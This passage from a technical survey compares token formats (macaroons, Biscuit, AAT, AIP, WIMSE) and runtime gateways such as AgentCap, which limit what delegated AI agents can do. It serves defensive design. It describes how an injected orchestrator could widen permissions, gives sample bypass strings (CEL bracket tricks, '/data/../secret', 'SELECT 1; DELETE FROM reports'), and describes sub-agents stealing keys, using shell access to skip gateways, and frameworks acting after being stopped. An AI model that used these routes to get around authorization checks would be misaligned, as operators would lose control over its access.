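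The issuer also can't determine what the task requires. It can check that the orchestrator may read the third-quarter report, but not whether the research agent needs that report or only the index. Liu and colleagues' records include a description of the work, but it may come from a misled orchestrator, so it isn't reliable evidence of what the agent needs.

South recommends Token Exchange for centrally managed systems. For more decentralised, changing networks, where revocation is harder, South recommends tokens that agents can narrow without contacting the issuer. Maria's company has one issuer and a short chain of known agents, so central exchange suits it. Narrowing offline makes more sense when sub-agents are numerous and short-lived, or when they have to keep delegating while they can't reach the issuer.

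## Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

If the orchestrator could make the research agent's token itself, it would not have to wait for the issuer. But the file store would then receive a token that the issuer had never seen, from an orchestrator that may be following a hidden instruction. The file store therefore needs proof that nobody has added a permission since the issuer signed the original token.

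### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further. Their design started from cookies, the small records a website stores in a browser to recognise it later. Cookies are simple and widely used, but Birgisson and colleagues object that they are easy to steal and carry broad authority.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code to check that nobody has changed the message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code, and the code doesn't reveal the key. To create a macaroon, the issuer chooses a secret key *K* and an identifier, and computes the first signature:

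sig₀ = HMAC(*K*, id)

A holder restricts the macaroon by adding a caveat, a condition that every request must meet. The current signature serves as the key for computing the next one:

sigᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sigᵢ, caveatᵢ)

The new macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest signature.

Suppose the orchestrator's macaroon has one caveat, "reading only", and the signature sig₁. The orchestrator adds the caveat "third-quarter report only" and uses sig₁ to compute a new signature, sig₂. It gives the research agent the identifier, both caveats and sig₂, but not sig₁. The research agent can use sig₂ to add a time limit for the reading agent. It can't remove the "third-quarter report only" caveat, because it would need sig₁, which it can't work out from sig₂.

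Deleting the caveat from the list doesn't help either. The file store uses *K* to recompute the chain from the identifier and the caveats it receives. Without the second caveat, it gets sig₁, which doesn't match the sig₂ that the research agent presents. Adding a caveat can't widen access, because a request must satisfy all of them. If the research agent added "payroll only", no request could satisfy both limits on files.

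The main drawback is that the file store needs *K*, or access to a service that has it. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that every verifier could then forge macaroons, since anyone with *K* can create one with no caveats. If the file store and the mail server shared one key, an attacker who took over the mail server could create macaroons for the file store. A company might accept that risk among its own services, but it would be unlikely to give *K* to a supplier.

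*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes tokens for agents based on macaroons, though Prakash notes that the proposal came without a protocol or an implementation.

### Public-key signatures and Biscuit

A signer creates a public-key signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. SPKI/SDSI, a certificate system older than macaroons, used such keys for delegation. It treats a public key as a principal and reduces a chain of certificates to the permissions and period of validity they have in common. Birgisson and colleagues presented macaroons as comparable to SPKI/SDSI in expressiveness and as easy to deploy as cookies.

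Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, combines the macaroon's growing list of restrictions with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a sequence of signed blocks. The issuer signs the first, and each holder who narrows the token adds another. A supplier's file store could check a token from Maria's employer using only the employer's public key, which would not let the store forge one.

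Biscuit also provides a common language for restrictions, a form of the logic language Datalog. A block that allows two tools might contain this check:

```
check if tool($t), ["search", "browse"].contains($t)
```

A call must pass the checks in every block. If the next block allows only `search`, the holder can no longer browse. If it instead lists `search` and `email`, the first block still prevents the holder from sending email. The holder can therefore use only the tools that every block lists, as with Muruaga's intersection of scopes.

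### The format of an attenuating token

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format for agents that stays closer to OAuth. An Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT) is a signed JSON token that uses the structured permission objects of RFC 9396. It lists the tools an agent may call and can limit the arguments of each. A holder can derive a narrower child token without contacting the issuer.

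In the draft's example, which is close to Maria's task, a root token lets its holder read two quarterly reports and search an index. Two minutes later, the holder derives a child token for one report. The table shows both tokens, assuming the orchestrator holds the root and the research agent holds the child.

| | Root token | Child token |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | issuer | orchestrator |
| Holder's public key | orchestrator's | research agent's |
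| Files it may read | third- and fourth-quarter reports | third-quarter report |
| Search tool | yes, with any arguments | no |
| Valid for | 3,600 seconds | 1,800 seconds |
| Delegation depth | 0, with a limit of 3 | 1, with a limit of 3 |
| Fingerprint of parent token | none | fingerprint of the root |

In the child, the permission looks like this:

```
"tools": {
  "read_file": {
    "path": {
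      "constraint_type": "exact",
      "value": "/data/q3-report.pdf"
    }
  }
}
```

Once a token limits any argument of a tool, the enforcement point refuses every argument that the token doesn't list. For example, the research agent could not add an instruction to fetch older versions of the report. It also could not leave out `path` and rely on a default.

To make the child token, the orchestrator's software chooses the tools and limits to pass on, adds the research agent's public key, sets an expiry time and signs the result with the orchestrator's private key. The research agent receives both tokens because the file store has to compare them.

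### The six invariants

Niyikiza sets six rules, called invariants, for every link between a parent and a child. The sixth also covers the call itself.

| Invariant | Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| I1, delegation authority | The parent's holder must sign the child | Someone who has only seen the parent making a child from it |
| I2, depth | The depth rises by exactly one per hop and stays within a limit that no holder can raise | A chain longer than the issuer intended |
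| I3, lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent | Access that outlasts the original grant |
| I4, capability | The child has only tools that the parent has, with limits at least as strict | Wider permissions |
| I5, linkage | The child contains the fingerprint of one exact parent | Someone attaching the child to a different grant |
| I6, possession | The presenter signs each call with the last holder's private key | Use of a copied token |

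I4 is the subset rule in a form that software can check, provided it can compare two limits on the same argument.

I5 matters when one key holds several tokens. Suppose the orchestrator has a root token for Maria's summary and another for an audit, and both allow it to read the third-quarter report. It derives a child token from the summary token. Without I5, the research agent could present that child with the audit token as its parent. This would add no permissions, but logs would attribute the work to the audit. If Maria cancelled the summary, the child could still work under the audit's approval.

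Niyikiza uses the looser version of the subset rule, which lets a child token have exactly the same permissions and lifetime as its parent. The draft allows this as a way to hand a task to another process with its own key.

### Verifying one call

Suppose the research agent asks to read the third-quarter report 300 seconds after the issuer created the root. It sends both tokens and a short proof, signed with its private key, that names the tool and the exact arguments. The enforcement point already has the issuer's public key. It carries out these steps and refuses the call if any check fails:

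1. It checks that the chain contains at least one token.
2. It checks the size of the tokens and makes sure that none appears twice.
3. It verifies the root's signature with the issuer's public key. It also checks that the root has depth 0, has no parent and has not expired.
4. It compares the child with the root. It verifies the child's signature with the orchestrator's public key, which it takes from the root, then checks depth, expiry, tools, limits on arguments and the parent's fingerprint.
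5. It checks that the number of tokens matches the child's depth. Here there are two tokens and the depth is 1.
6. It checks the call against the child. The child allows `read_file`, and the path is the permitted one.
7. It verifies the signed proof with the research agent's public key, which it takes from the child. The proof must name this child, this tool and these arguments, and its time must be within about 30 seconds of the enforcement point's clock.
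8. It permits the call.

Suppose the research agent tries to read the payroll by writing its own child of the root. It has a copy of the root but lacks the orchestrator's private key, so it signs with its own. The signature check in step 4 fails, which enforces I1.

A compromised orchestrator could sign with the right key. If it gave the child the payroll file as well as the third-quarter report, the comparison of argument limits in step 4 would fail under I4, because the root doesn't allow the payroll file. If it set the child to expire one second after the root, the expiry check would fail under I3.

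The research agent could also derive a token for the reading agent from its own child token. The new token could not include the fourth-quarter report, although the root token allows it, because the enforcement point compares each token with its immediate parent.

An agent can write an invalid token, so the protection comes entirely from the enforcement point. Niyikiza states that an enforcement point that skips or mishandles I4 doesn't contain the damage at all.

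### What offline verification leaves open

Verifying the chain requires no network connection, but preventing repeated calls may require one. Someone who captured the research agent's signed proof could reuse it for about a minute. This may be harmless for reading a file, but for actions such as sending mail or deleting data, Niyikiza requires the enforcement point to keep a record of the proofs it has accepted. If a company has several mail servers, they would need to share that record, or each proof would need to name the server it is for.

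An AAT identifies its holder only by a key. The draft leaves each company to find out which agent or organisation the key belongs to. A misled orchestrator could therefore issue a valid child token to an attacker's key, and the attacker could use the token to read the report if they could reach the file store. A central issuer could refuse to create a token for an unknown agent.

The base format also has no field that identifies Maria. Niyikiza left out the usual subject field because nothing in the chain would prove it correct. Developers can add a name, but the verification steps don't check that it stays the same from one token to the next. It's easier to see whom an action was for in the OAuth formats that keep Maria as the subject.

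The issuer doesn't have to record child tokens either. This saves work when an orchestrator creates hundreds of sub-agents, but unlike with Token Exchange, the issuer can't log what each one received. Enforcement points receive only the chains that agents present, so there may be no list of the chains that agents never used.

### The dispute over parent tokens

Niyikiza announced the draft on the IETF OAuth working group's mailing list on 15 June 2026. Neil Madden (2026), a security specialist who has contributed to the group, replied the same day. He liked the idea but asked why the design didn't simply use macaroons, and whether the tokens had to cross organisational boundaries. He also suggested SPKI/SDSI as related work.

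Madden's main objection was that an AAT remains valid after its holder derives a child from it. When a holder adds a caveat to a macaroon, the new macaroon no longer contains the previous signature, so its recipient can't return to the wider version. With AATs, the research agent receives the root token as part of the chain. He asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from sending the root, or any other parent token, back to an agent higher up.

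Niyikiza (2026) answered that the tokens were meant to cross organisational boundaries, which is why they have public-key signatures. Keeping parent tokens valid was also deliberate, because an orchestrator often makes several narrower tokens while continuing to work with its own. To use a copy of the root token, the research agent would also have to sign the call with the orchestrator's private key.

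But Niyikiza conceded that anyone who steals a holder's key can use the full authority of that holder's token until it expires or someone revokes it. He also accepted that AATs lack the property that Madden valued in macaroons, and promised to add the comparison to the draft. Version 01, the latest as of October 2026, doesn't include it.

The two designs protect against different kinds of theft. A copied AAT is useless without the matching private key, but a thief who copies the research agent's macaroon can use it immediately, because macaroons don't require proof that the presenter holds a key. Macaroons do, however, let an orchestrator give up access by adding a caveat and deleting every copy of the old signature. With an AAT, it would have to destroy its private key, which it may need for other tokens.

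Niyikiza's answer also depends on agents not sharing private keys across a delegation, which may not hold when they run on one computer. Sub-agents often run under the same account as their parent, so a research agent that can run shell commands may be able to read the orchestrator's key from a file. It could then use the root token and pass every signature check. To prevent this, developers have to keep each key where other agents' tools can't reach it. The draft recommends separate keys for agents that plan work and agents that call tools.

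### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit. It adds a way to identify agents and specifies how to send tokens over MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. Another IETF draft has the same name but is a separate design based on decentralized identifiers.

Prakash calls AIP's tokens invocation-bound capability tokens. A single hop uses an ordinary signed JSON token, while longer chains use a Biscuit token whose first block names the original authority and sets the permissions, budget, expiry time and maximum depth. Each delegation adds a block that must state a reason for delegating. When the work ends, the last agent can add a block with a fingerprint of the result and the cost. The signature on this final block shows which agent reported the result, but the report may still be false.

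In one example, the root has a budget of $5.00, a research agent receives $0.50, and its sub-agent receives $0.10. Each amount is a ceiling for one token, and no verifier adds up the spending, so several research agents could together exceed the root's budget, as they could under Muruaga's ceilings.

Prakash measured chained tokens with two versions of the software on one computer:

| Delegations | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Verification time, Python | Verification time, Rust |
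|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 2 | 1,172 bytes | 1,316 bytes | 0.248 ms | 0.403 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
| 4 | 1,856 bytes | 2,072 bytes | 0.379 ms | 0.625 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

Both size and time grow steadily with each delegation. The Rust library is slower than the Python one, although Rust programs usually run faster, because, Prakash explains, it evaluates the rules more thoroughly. In ten runs where an orchestrator using Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated to a specialist, AIP took an average of 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms, and the language model took nearly all the rest.

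These figures show that the cryptography takes little time, but they don't measure how much time an agent saves by avoiding a central issuer. Prakash compared AIP with no authentication and left a comparison with OAuth to later work. The tests also ran without a real network between the agent and the tool. If an issuer's identity is a web address, the verifier has to fetch the issuer's public key from that address.

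AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six, but it didn't stop an agent from delegating too many times or giving an empty reason for a delegation. AIP itself introduced the rule against empty reasons, so it's not surprising that only AIP enforced it.

Biscuit's signatures prove that successive key holders added the blocks in order, but not that each block grants no more than the one before. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026), an IETF draft from August, makes this correction to the March paper, which describes narrowing as a cryptographic guarantee. The checks on tools still work, because every block must allow the call. The earlier version also wrote budget ceilings as checks, but their results depended on the budget figure that the verifier supplied, so they could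 reject a valid chain or accept any budget. The August draft bans such checks and requires the verifier to compare each block's ceiling with the nearest earlier one.

The March tests included attempts to raise a budget. The software rejected them all, so the tests passed even though the encoding was unsound.

AIP lets the first block name the person the agents act for, and no later block may change that name. In Maria's case, this would record whom the agents act for, which an AAT leaves out. However, AIP's seven verification steps don't prove that the agent presenting a token is the one it was issued to. An enforcement point that followed only those steps could accept a stolen token until it expired.

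### The WIMSE delegation chain

WIMSE is an IETF working group on how running programs identify themselves to one another across different systems. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes to the group a token format that closely resembles AATs. Each token carries its holder's key, its delegation depth and the fingerprint of its parent token. Asor hopes to merge the two designs and names SPKI/SDSI as their historical ancestor.

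Asor names each permission, such as `crm.read` for reading a customer database. The name `crm.*` covers every permission that begins with `crm.`, but not `crmx.read`. A separate list can set limits, such as a maximum of 5,000 rows. As in Muruaga's system, the child's permissions are the intersection of the parent's token and the new request. The enforcement point still compares every pair of tokens, since a compromised agent might calculate the intersection differently.

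Both drafts have a field called `del_max_depth`, but they count depth differently, so a company that mixed the formats might refuse legitimate work or allow an extra delegation. If the field is 3, an AAT chain can contain three delegations after the root, but Asor's verification steps require the last token's depth to be less than 3, which allows only two.

The verification steps are also less precise about signatures, because they require a valid signature on every token but specify which key to use only for the root. An implementer would probably use the key of the parent's holder, as Niyikiza requires. But if they accepted whatever key came with the token, a sub-agent with a copy of its parent's token could issue itself a new child token with all of the parent's permissions. The fingerprint would still be correct, because it depends only on the parent token's text.

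Asor acknowledges that parent tokens remain valid, as Madden pointed out about AATs. The draft relies on holder keys, short lifetimes and a list of revoked tokens that enforcement points can store. It suggests that tokens for agents that call tools last only seconds to minutes.

Asor also describes offline verification and a central delegation server as two halves of one design. If a server takes part in every hop, it already has a record of what each parent holds, so the proofs inside the tokens are redundant. The proofs are useful when a file store has to reconstruct that record without contacting the server. Maria's employer could combine the two by having its issuer create a short-lived root token for each task and letting the orchestrator derive the rest.

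### Drafts, prototypes and standards

The three proposals for agents compare as follows:

| | AAT | AIP, chained tokens | WIMSE delegation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | one signed token per hop | one Biscuit token with a block per hop | one signed token per hop |
| Proof of the holder's key | required for every call | not established by the seven steps | required for every call |
| Size | about 1–4 KB per token, estimated | 2.2–2.4 KB after five delegations, measured | not published |
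| Verification time | not published | 0.45–0.75 ms after five delegations | not published |
| Software | reference implementation | Python and Rust prototypes | none described |
| IETF status | individual draft, June 2026 | individual draft, August 2026 | individual draft, September 2026 |

Niyikiza warns that a chain of two or more AATs will often exceed the 4–8 KB that common web servers accept in a request's header, and recommends sending it in the body instead. A chain with five delegations would contain six tokens and take up 6–24 KB, by the draft's estimate. The chains measured for AIP fit in a header, but the test tokens had simple permissions, and longer lists of tools would make them larger.

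None of the three is an IETF standard. They all reuse established parts, such as signed JSON tokens or standard public-key signatures, but their rules for deriving and checking a chain are new. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, provides the AAT reference implementation, which also has its own binary encoding. Formal verification of the I4 rules is unfinished. An automated search found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values, but this doesn't prove the general case. Prakash has not tested AIP in a production system with real users.

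The older formats are more mature. Prakash says Biscuit has well-tested libraries in several programming languages. Macaroons have been public since 2014, but Madden (2024) notes in *Introduction to Macaroons* that they have no formal standard. Two companies that use them would still have to agree on what their caveats mean.

The token format also makes no difference at a server that doesn't require a token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security firm Knostic checked about 2,000 MCP servers and found that none had authentication.

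## Checking that one permission is narrower than another

An enforcement point that compares only tool names will miss many ways of widening a permission. Suppose Maria may email anyone, but her orchestrator may email only one colleague, Ben. If the orchestrator gave a sub-agent permission to email anyone, the tool names would still match, because the orchestrator's permission and the sub-agent's are both for `send_mail`. The enforcement point therefore also has to compare the limits on each argument, such as which addresses are allowed.

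### Comparing two limits

A constraint allows some values of an argument and refuses the rest. The subsumption check tests whether the parent's constraint allows everything that the child's allows:

c(child) ⊑ c(parent) means that, for every value *v*, if c(child) allows *v*, then c(parent) allows *v*.

Niyikiza notes in the AAT draft that there are usually infinitely many possible arguments, so a program can't test them one at a time. It has to work out whether one permission is narrower than the other from the two constraints as written.

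Checking a single call is much easier, because there is only one value to test. When the research agent requests `/data/q3-report.pdf`, the enforcement point tests that path against the last token in the chain. This is enough only if the last token is narrower than those above it, which the subsumption checks between neighbouring tokens must establish.

Designers can avoid comparing constraints by testing each call against every restriction in the chain, as macaroons and Biscuit do. But the latest restriction alone may not show what the holder can do, because an earlier one may be stricter. With an AAT, anyone who has the chain can detect a widened permission before any call is made. A mistake in the comparison is more serious, though, because no later step tests the call against the parent's limits.

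### Lists, ranges and recipients

For lists and numbers, the comparison takes only a few simple operations. The table gives examples that follow the AAT rules.

| Argument | Parent's limit | Child that passes | Child that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| File to read | third- or fourth-quarter report | third-quarter report | payroll |
| Number of rows | 0 to 5,000 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 10,000 |
| List of recipients | only Ben, Chloe and Dev | only Ben | only Ben and a stranger |
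| Excluded recipient | anyone but the press office | anyone but the press office and suppliers | anyone but suppliers |
| Required recipients | must include the auditor | must include the auditor and Ben | must include Ben |

A child may only remove values from its parent's list of permitted values, and may only add exclusions and required recipients. The child in the last row fails because it could send mail to Ben without including the auditor, which its parent could not do.

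If the parent's range covers only numbers above 0 and the child's range includes 0, the check must fail because the child's range allows a value that the parent's does not. The check must also fail if the parent's range has an upper limit and the child's has none.

The core AAT rules constrain each argument separately, much as Muruaga's system checks resources and actions separately. The orchestrator would therefore need two tokens to allow mailing the report only to Ben and the appendix only to Chloe.

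### Why a checker may refuse a valid narrowing

Suppose the parent allows 0 to 5,000 rows and the child lists two permitted values, 100 and 500. The child is narrower, but the AAT rules don't cover a child list under a parent range, so the enforcement point must refuse it. The orchestrator can instead issue a separate token for each value, or use a range of 100 to 500, which passes but also allows the numbers in between.

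Combined limits can cause similar refusals. Suppose a parent requires a number to be at most 100 and also at most 50. A child with the single limit "at most 40" is stricter than both, but it fails because the rules require a different child limit to match each parent limit. A child with the limits "at most 40" and "at most 80" passes, because 40 can be matched with 50 and 80 with 100. If the checker first matches 40 with 100, it is left comparing 80 with 50, which fails, so it has to try the other pairing.

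These refusals cause delays, and the orchestrator may have to rewrite the token or ask the issuer for a new one. Accepting a widening is worse, because the sub-agent gains a permission its parent lacked and can pass it on. Niyikiza therefore requires every comparison procedure to be sound, meaning that it may reject a valid narrowing it can't verify but must never accept a widening.

### Patterns, regular expressions and policy expressions

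File patterns, regular expressions and policy expressions can describe large sets of values briefly, but they are harder to compare. In a file pattern such as `/data/*`, the star stands for any name. A regular expression can describe text in more detail. For example, `[a-z]+@company\.example` matches every address at the company that has only lower-case letters before the @ sign. A policy expression is a condition such as `amount < 10000`.

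For regular expressions in the textbook sense, a program can always decide whether one matches only text that another also matches. It converts both into finite-state machines, then searches for text that the child's machine accepts and the parent's rejects. But for an expression with *n* symbols, this search may need a machine with about 2ⁿ states. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Many programming languages also let an expression refer back to text it has already matched, and with that feature no program can decide every case.

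Version 00 of the AAT draft, from March 2026, allowed patterns, regular expressions and conditions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing policies. It also allowed negation, which reverses another constraint. Niyikiza defined no general method for comparing any of these and relied on simple rules about their text:

| Constraint | Parent | Child that the rules accept | Narrower child that they refuse |
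|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | `/data/*` | `/data/q3*` | `/data/*.pdf` |
| Regular expression | `[a-z]+@company\.example` | `ben@company.example` as an exact value | `b[a-z]+@company\.example` |
| CEL | `amount < 10000` | `(amount < 10000) && (amount < 5000)` | `amount < 5000` |
| Negation | not A or B | not A or B | not A, B or C |

The CEL rule required the child to copy its parent's condition and add further conditions after `&&`, which means "and". Each part had to be in brackets because CEL applies "and" before `||`, which means "or". Without that requirement, a misled orchestrator could write:

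```
(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

This begins with the parent's condition, but it allows any amount below 1,000,000, a hundred times the parent's limit.

Version 00 told enforcement points to check the brackets by counting them, but didn't mention brackets inside quoted text. A simple counter would accept this expression:

```
(amount < 10000) && ("(" == "") || (true || ")" == "")
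```

If the counter includes the two quoted brackets, it treats everything after `&&` as one bracketed condition. CEL treats the quoted brackets as ordinary text, so it parses the expression as two conditions joined by "or". The second is always true, so the token allows any amount.

The pattern rules were flawed even when a program followed them exactly. Version 00 defined the star as matching any text without a slash, so `/data/*` covers `/data/q3-report.pdf` but not `/data/reports/q3-report.pdf`. Yet the draft gave `/data/reports/*` as a valid narrowing of `/data/*`, although it allows files that `/data/*` doesn't. Niyikiza probably meant `/data/*` to include subfolders, since the draft elsewhere describes it as the full `/data` subtree. The automated search for counterexamples would not have revealed this, because it covered set-based constraints, such as lists of permitted values, not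 patterns.

### What version 01 removed

The June version reduced the core constraint types from thirteen to nine by removing patterns, regular expressions, CEL and negation. Removing negation has little effect, since a token can still list excluded values and a child can add to that list. Removing patterns matters more, because the core types can no longer express "any file in the reports folder". The orchestrator has to list every file, and a file added later needs a new token from a principal that is allowed to read it. If that happens often, developers may give up and allow every path.

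Designers can add other constraint types as extensions by registering them, but both versions set three requirements for the comparison procedure:

- It must be decidable, meaning that it always finishes, and it can't depend on solving problems that are impractically hard in general.
- It must be sound.
- It must be deterministic, so that any two programs that implement it give the same answer.

An extension for regular expressions could still meet these requirements by accepting only identical text or single matching values, as version 00 did. It would also have to specify a dialect, which version 00 left to each implementer. Otherwise, one enforcement point might require an expression to match the whole address while another accepts a partial match. With partial matching, the company's expression would also accept `ben@company.example.attacker.example`.

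Niyikiza mentions Cedar, a language for authorization policies, as a possible basis for richer extensions. The designer would still have to specify how to compare two policies, since a language for deciding whether to allow a single call doesn't necessarily include a method for this. Enforcement points don't have to support every extension, but they must refuse a call if they encounter an unfamiliar type. A company's valid token could therefore fail at a supplier's file store.

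### Paths that lead somewhere else

The path `/data/../secret` begins with `/data/`, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so a file store that follows the path opens `/secret`. An enforcement point that checked only the beginning of the path would permit the call.

To prevent this, the enforcement point has to normalise the path before comparing it, by resolving the dots and removing repeated slashes. Niyikiza includes a sample extension that does this for permissions covering everything under one folder. The extension also compares whole folder names. The sample in version 00 only checked that the normalised path began with the permitted folder's path, so permission for `/data` would also have covered `/database`.

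Version 00 did not require normalisation for ordinary patterns, so its comparison rule could accept a child token that reached files outside the parent's path. If a parent token allowed `/data/*`, an orchestrator could issue a child token for `/data/../*`. The rule would accept the child because its fixed part, `/data/../`, begins with `/data/`. The child's holder could then request `/data/../secret`, which matches the child's pattern, and a file store that resolved the `..` would open `/secret`.

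An exact constraint on `/data/q3-report.pdf` avoids the problem by refusing every other spelling, even `/data/./q3-report.pdf`, which leads to the same file. But if the file store uses links, the text of a path doesn't show where it leads. If `/data/latest` is a link to the payroll folder, normalisation leaves the path unchanged and it passes the check. Niyikiza makes the tool responsible for finding the correct resource, so whoever runs the file store has to control its links.

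Network addresses can also be written in several ways. Many programs accept `2130706433` or `0x7f000001` in place of `127.0.0.1`, the address a computer uses for itself. Niyikiza's sample constraints for addresses convert such forms before comparing them.

### Arguments that the token does not mention

A mail tool may accept `to`, `subject`, `body` and `bcc`, which adds recipients the others can't see. If a token allowed only Ben in the `to` field and the enforcement point ignored arguments the token didn't mention, a misled orchestrator could send Ben the summary and use `bcc` to copy it to a stranger.

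With an AAT this call would fail, because the enforcement point refuses unlisted arguments once the token limits any of them. The issuer can still permit free text in the subject and body with a wildcard, a constraint that accepts any value:

```
"send_mail": {
  "to":      { "constraint_type": "exact",
               "value": "ben@company.example" },
  "subject": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" },
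  "body":    { "constraint_type": "wildcard" }
}
```

This token does not allow any call that includes `bcc`. It also does not allow mail without a subject, because the core rules have no optional constraints. But the entry `"send_mail": {}` allows every argument, including `bcc`, because it lists no constraints. An issuer who forgets to constrain a tool therefore grants full use of it.

A narrower child must therefore list exactly the same arguments as its parent, unless the parent lists none, in which case the child may add some. If the child also listed `bcc`, each of its calls would have to include that argument, and the parent would reject them all. If the child dropped `subject`, its calls would have to leave out an argument the parent requires, so the parent would reject those too. These restrictions also mean that agents with existing constrained tokens can't use or pass on options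 added to the mail tool later.

### Effects that the text does not show

A child token can pass every comparison and still allow the harm its issuer meant to prevent. Suppose the orchestrator withholds `send_mail` from the research agent but gives it a calendar tool that emails invitations. The check passes because the child token lists fewer tools than its parent, but the research agent can still send text to strangers in an invitation. Detecting this requires knowing what each tool does.

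Tool names can also clash, as permission names can between companies. For example, `read_file` might open reports on one server and payroll records on another. Niyikiza also recommends names based on web addresses, which enforcement points must compare character by character.

A tool may also change after Maria has granted permission to use it. An update could make the search tool return whole documents instead of titles without changing its name or arguments. Niyikiza advised adding a version number or fingerprint to the tool's name, as in `https://billing-agent.example.com/tools/charge/v2`, so that everyone in the chain would refer to the same description of the tool. The June version dropped this advice. A version number helps only if the tool's operator changes it when the behaviour changes, and a fingerprint of the description doesn't cover the tool's code.

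Arguments that accept free text are the hardest to limit. Version 00's example token allowed any search that matched `*public*`, which would include "salaries not yet public". Version 01 replaced the pattern with two permitted searches, "public filings" and "public releases". This prevents such searches, but an agent limited to two phrases is of little use for research.

Database queries have the same weakness. A rule that every query must begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading data, still allows `SELECT * FROM payroll`. Some databases also accept several commands at once, so `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM reports` could satisfy the rule and delete the reports. Shell commands are even harder to compare because they can run any program, and no method can decide in general whether one program does only what another does.

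A developer can avoid much of this by replacing the free-text tool with a more specific one. For example, `get_total` could take arguments for the quarter and the type of cost, which a token can limit with ordinary lists. If an agent needs to write its own queries, the developer can give it a database account that can read only the tables for its task. The database then enforces the limit when it runs the query, so the enforcement point doesn't have to work out what the query will do.

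## Runtime checks, revocation and limits on further delegation

A token can be narrower than its parent in every respect and still be out of date, because Maria may have cancelled the task after the orchestrator created the token. The enforcement point therefore has to check each call as it happens. The check protects the file store only if agents have no other way to reach it.

### One call through AgentCap

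*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that checks every call an agent makes to its MCP tools. The model submits each proposed call with a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model compares the proposal with rules the developer has written. If the proposal passes, the engine signs a short-lived token for one action on one resource. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

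An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session if the developer's rules allow it. For action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry time *e* and remaining delegations *d*, the child token must satisfy:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Unlike an AAT, the child token can't cover fewer files than its parent. AgentCap narrows the action and resource earlier, when the policy engine issues the first token. In Maria's task, the tokens might look like this:

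| Holder | Signed by | Permission | Calls | Seconds left | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | policy engine | read third-quarter report | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| Research agent | orchestrator | the same | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Reading agent | research agent | the same | 1 | 10 | 0 |

When the reading agent asks for the report, the gateway starts with the last token and works back to the first:

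1. It verifies the research agent's signature on the reading agent's token. It compares the token's limits with a record of the research agent's limits at the time of delegation, and checks that nobody has revoked the token.
2. It does the same for the research agent's token, using the orchestrator's signature and limits.
3. It checks that the orchestrator's token is still valid and verifies the policy engine's signature on it.

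The gateway also checks that the reading agent is the one presenting the token, that the token has not expired and has a call left, and that the call matches the permitted action and resource. If every check passes, the gateway forwards the call and returns the report. If someone has revoked the orchestrator's token, the call fails at the third step, even though the reading agent's own token has not been revoked. The gateway validates the chain again for every call.

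Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all 949 attacks in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent, another suite of injection attacks. They ran each condition once.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without | With | Change in completion without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% | −3.1 points |
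| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% | −5.9 points |

These figures provide little evidence about delegation, because both suites test single agents. AgentCap also applies several other checks, such as refusing to pay a recipient whose name appears only in untrusted text. In small controlled scenarios that did test delegation, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse it in an unrelated session.

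AgentCap also did better than Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, agents under attack completed 74.88% of user tasks with AgentCap and 59.64% with Progent. But the researchers wrote AgentCap's policies in advance from the tool descriptions and AgentDojo's own list of user tasks, while a model wrote Progent's policies during the runs. A company would rarely know its users' tasks so precisely.

The checks are fast. The median time was 0.067 ms to issue a token, 0.080 ms to verify one and 0.151 ms for a three-level chain. The researchers don't report how much time AgentCap adds to a complete task.

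### Every route to the resource

AgentCap's guarantee assumes that an attacker can't bypass the gateway. Suppose the reading agent has a token for one report, but also a shell tool on a computer where the company's file store appears as an ordinary folder. It can open the payroll with one command, without the request going through the gateway. The operator can prevent this by configuring the file store to accept connections only from the gateway and running shell commands in a sandbox that can't reach the folder.

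The framework that runs the agents is also a poor place to put the enforcement point. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in six open-source frameworks, some actions could still take effect after an operator paused or stopped a run. It recommends a gate outside the framework.

### A narrow token beside a broad login

A sub-agent's real permissions include those of every credential it can reach:

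usable permissions = permissions in its token ∪ permissions of any other credential within reach.

If the reading agent's token covers one report but the agent can also use Maria's login, it can do everything Maria can. The subset check still passes, because it examines only the token. Agents on one computer can share credentials in several ways:

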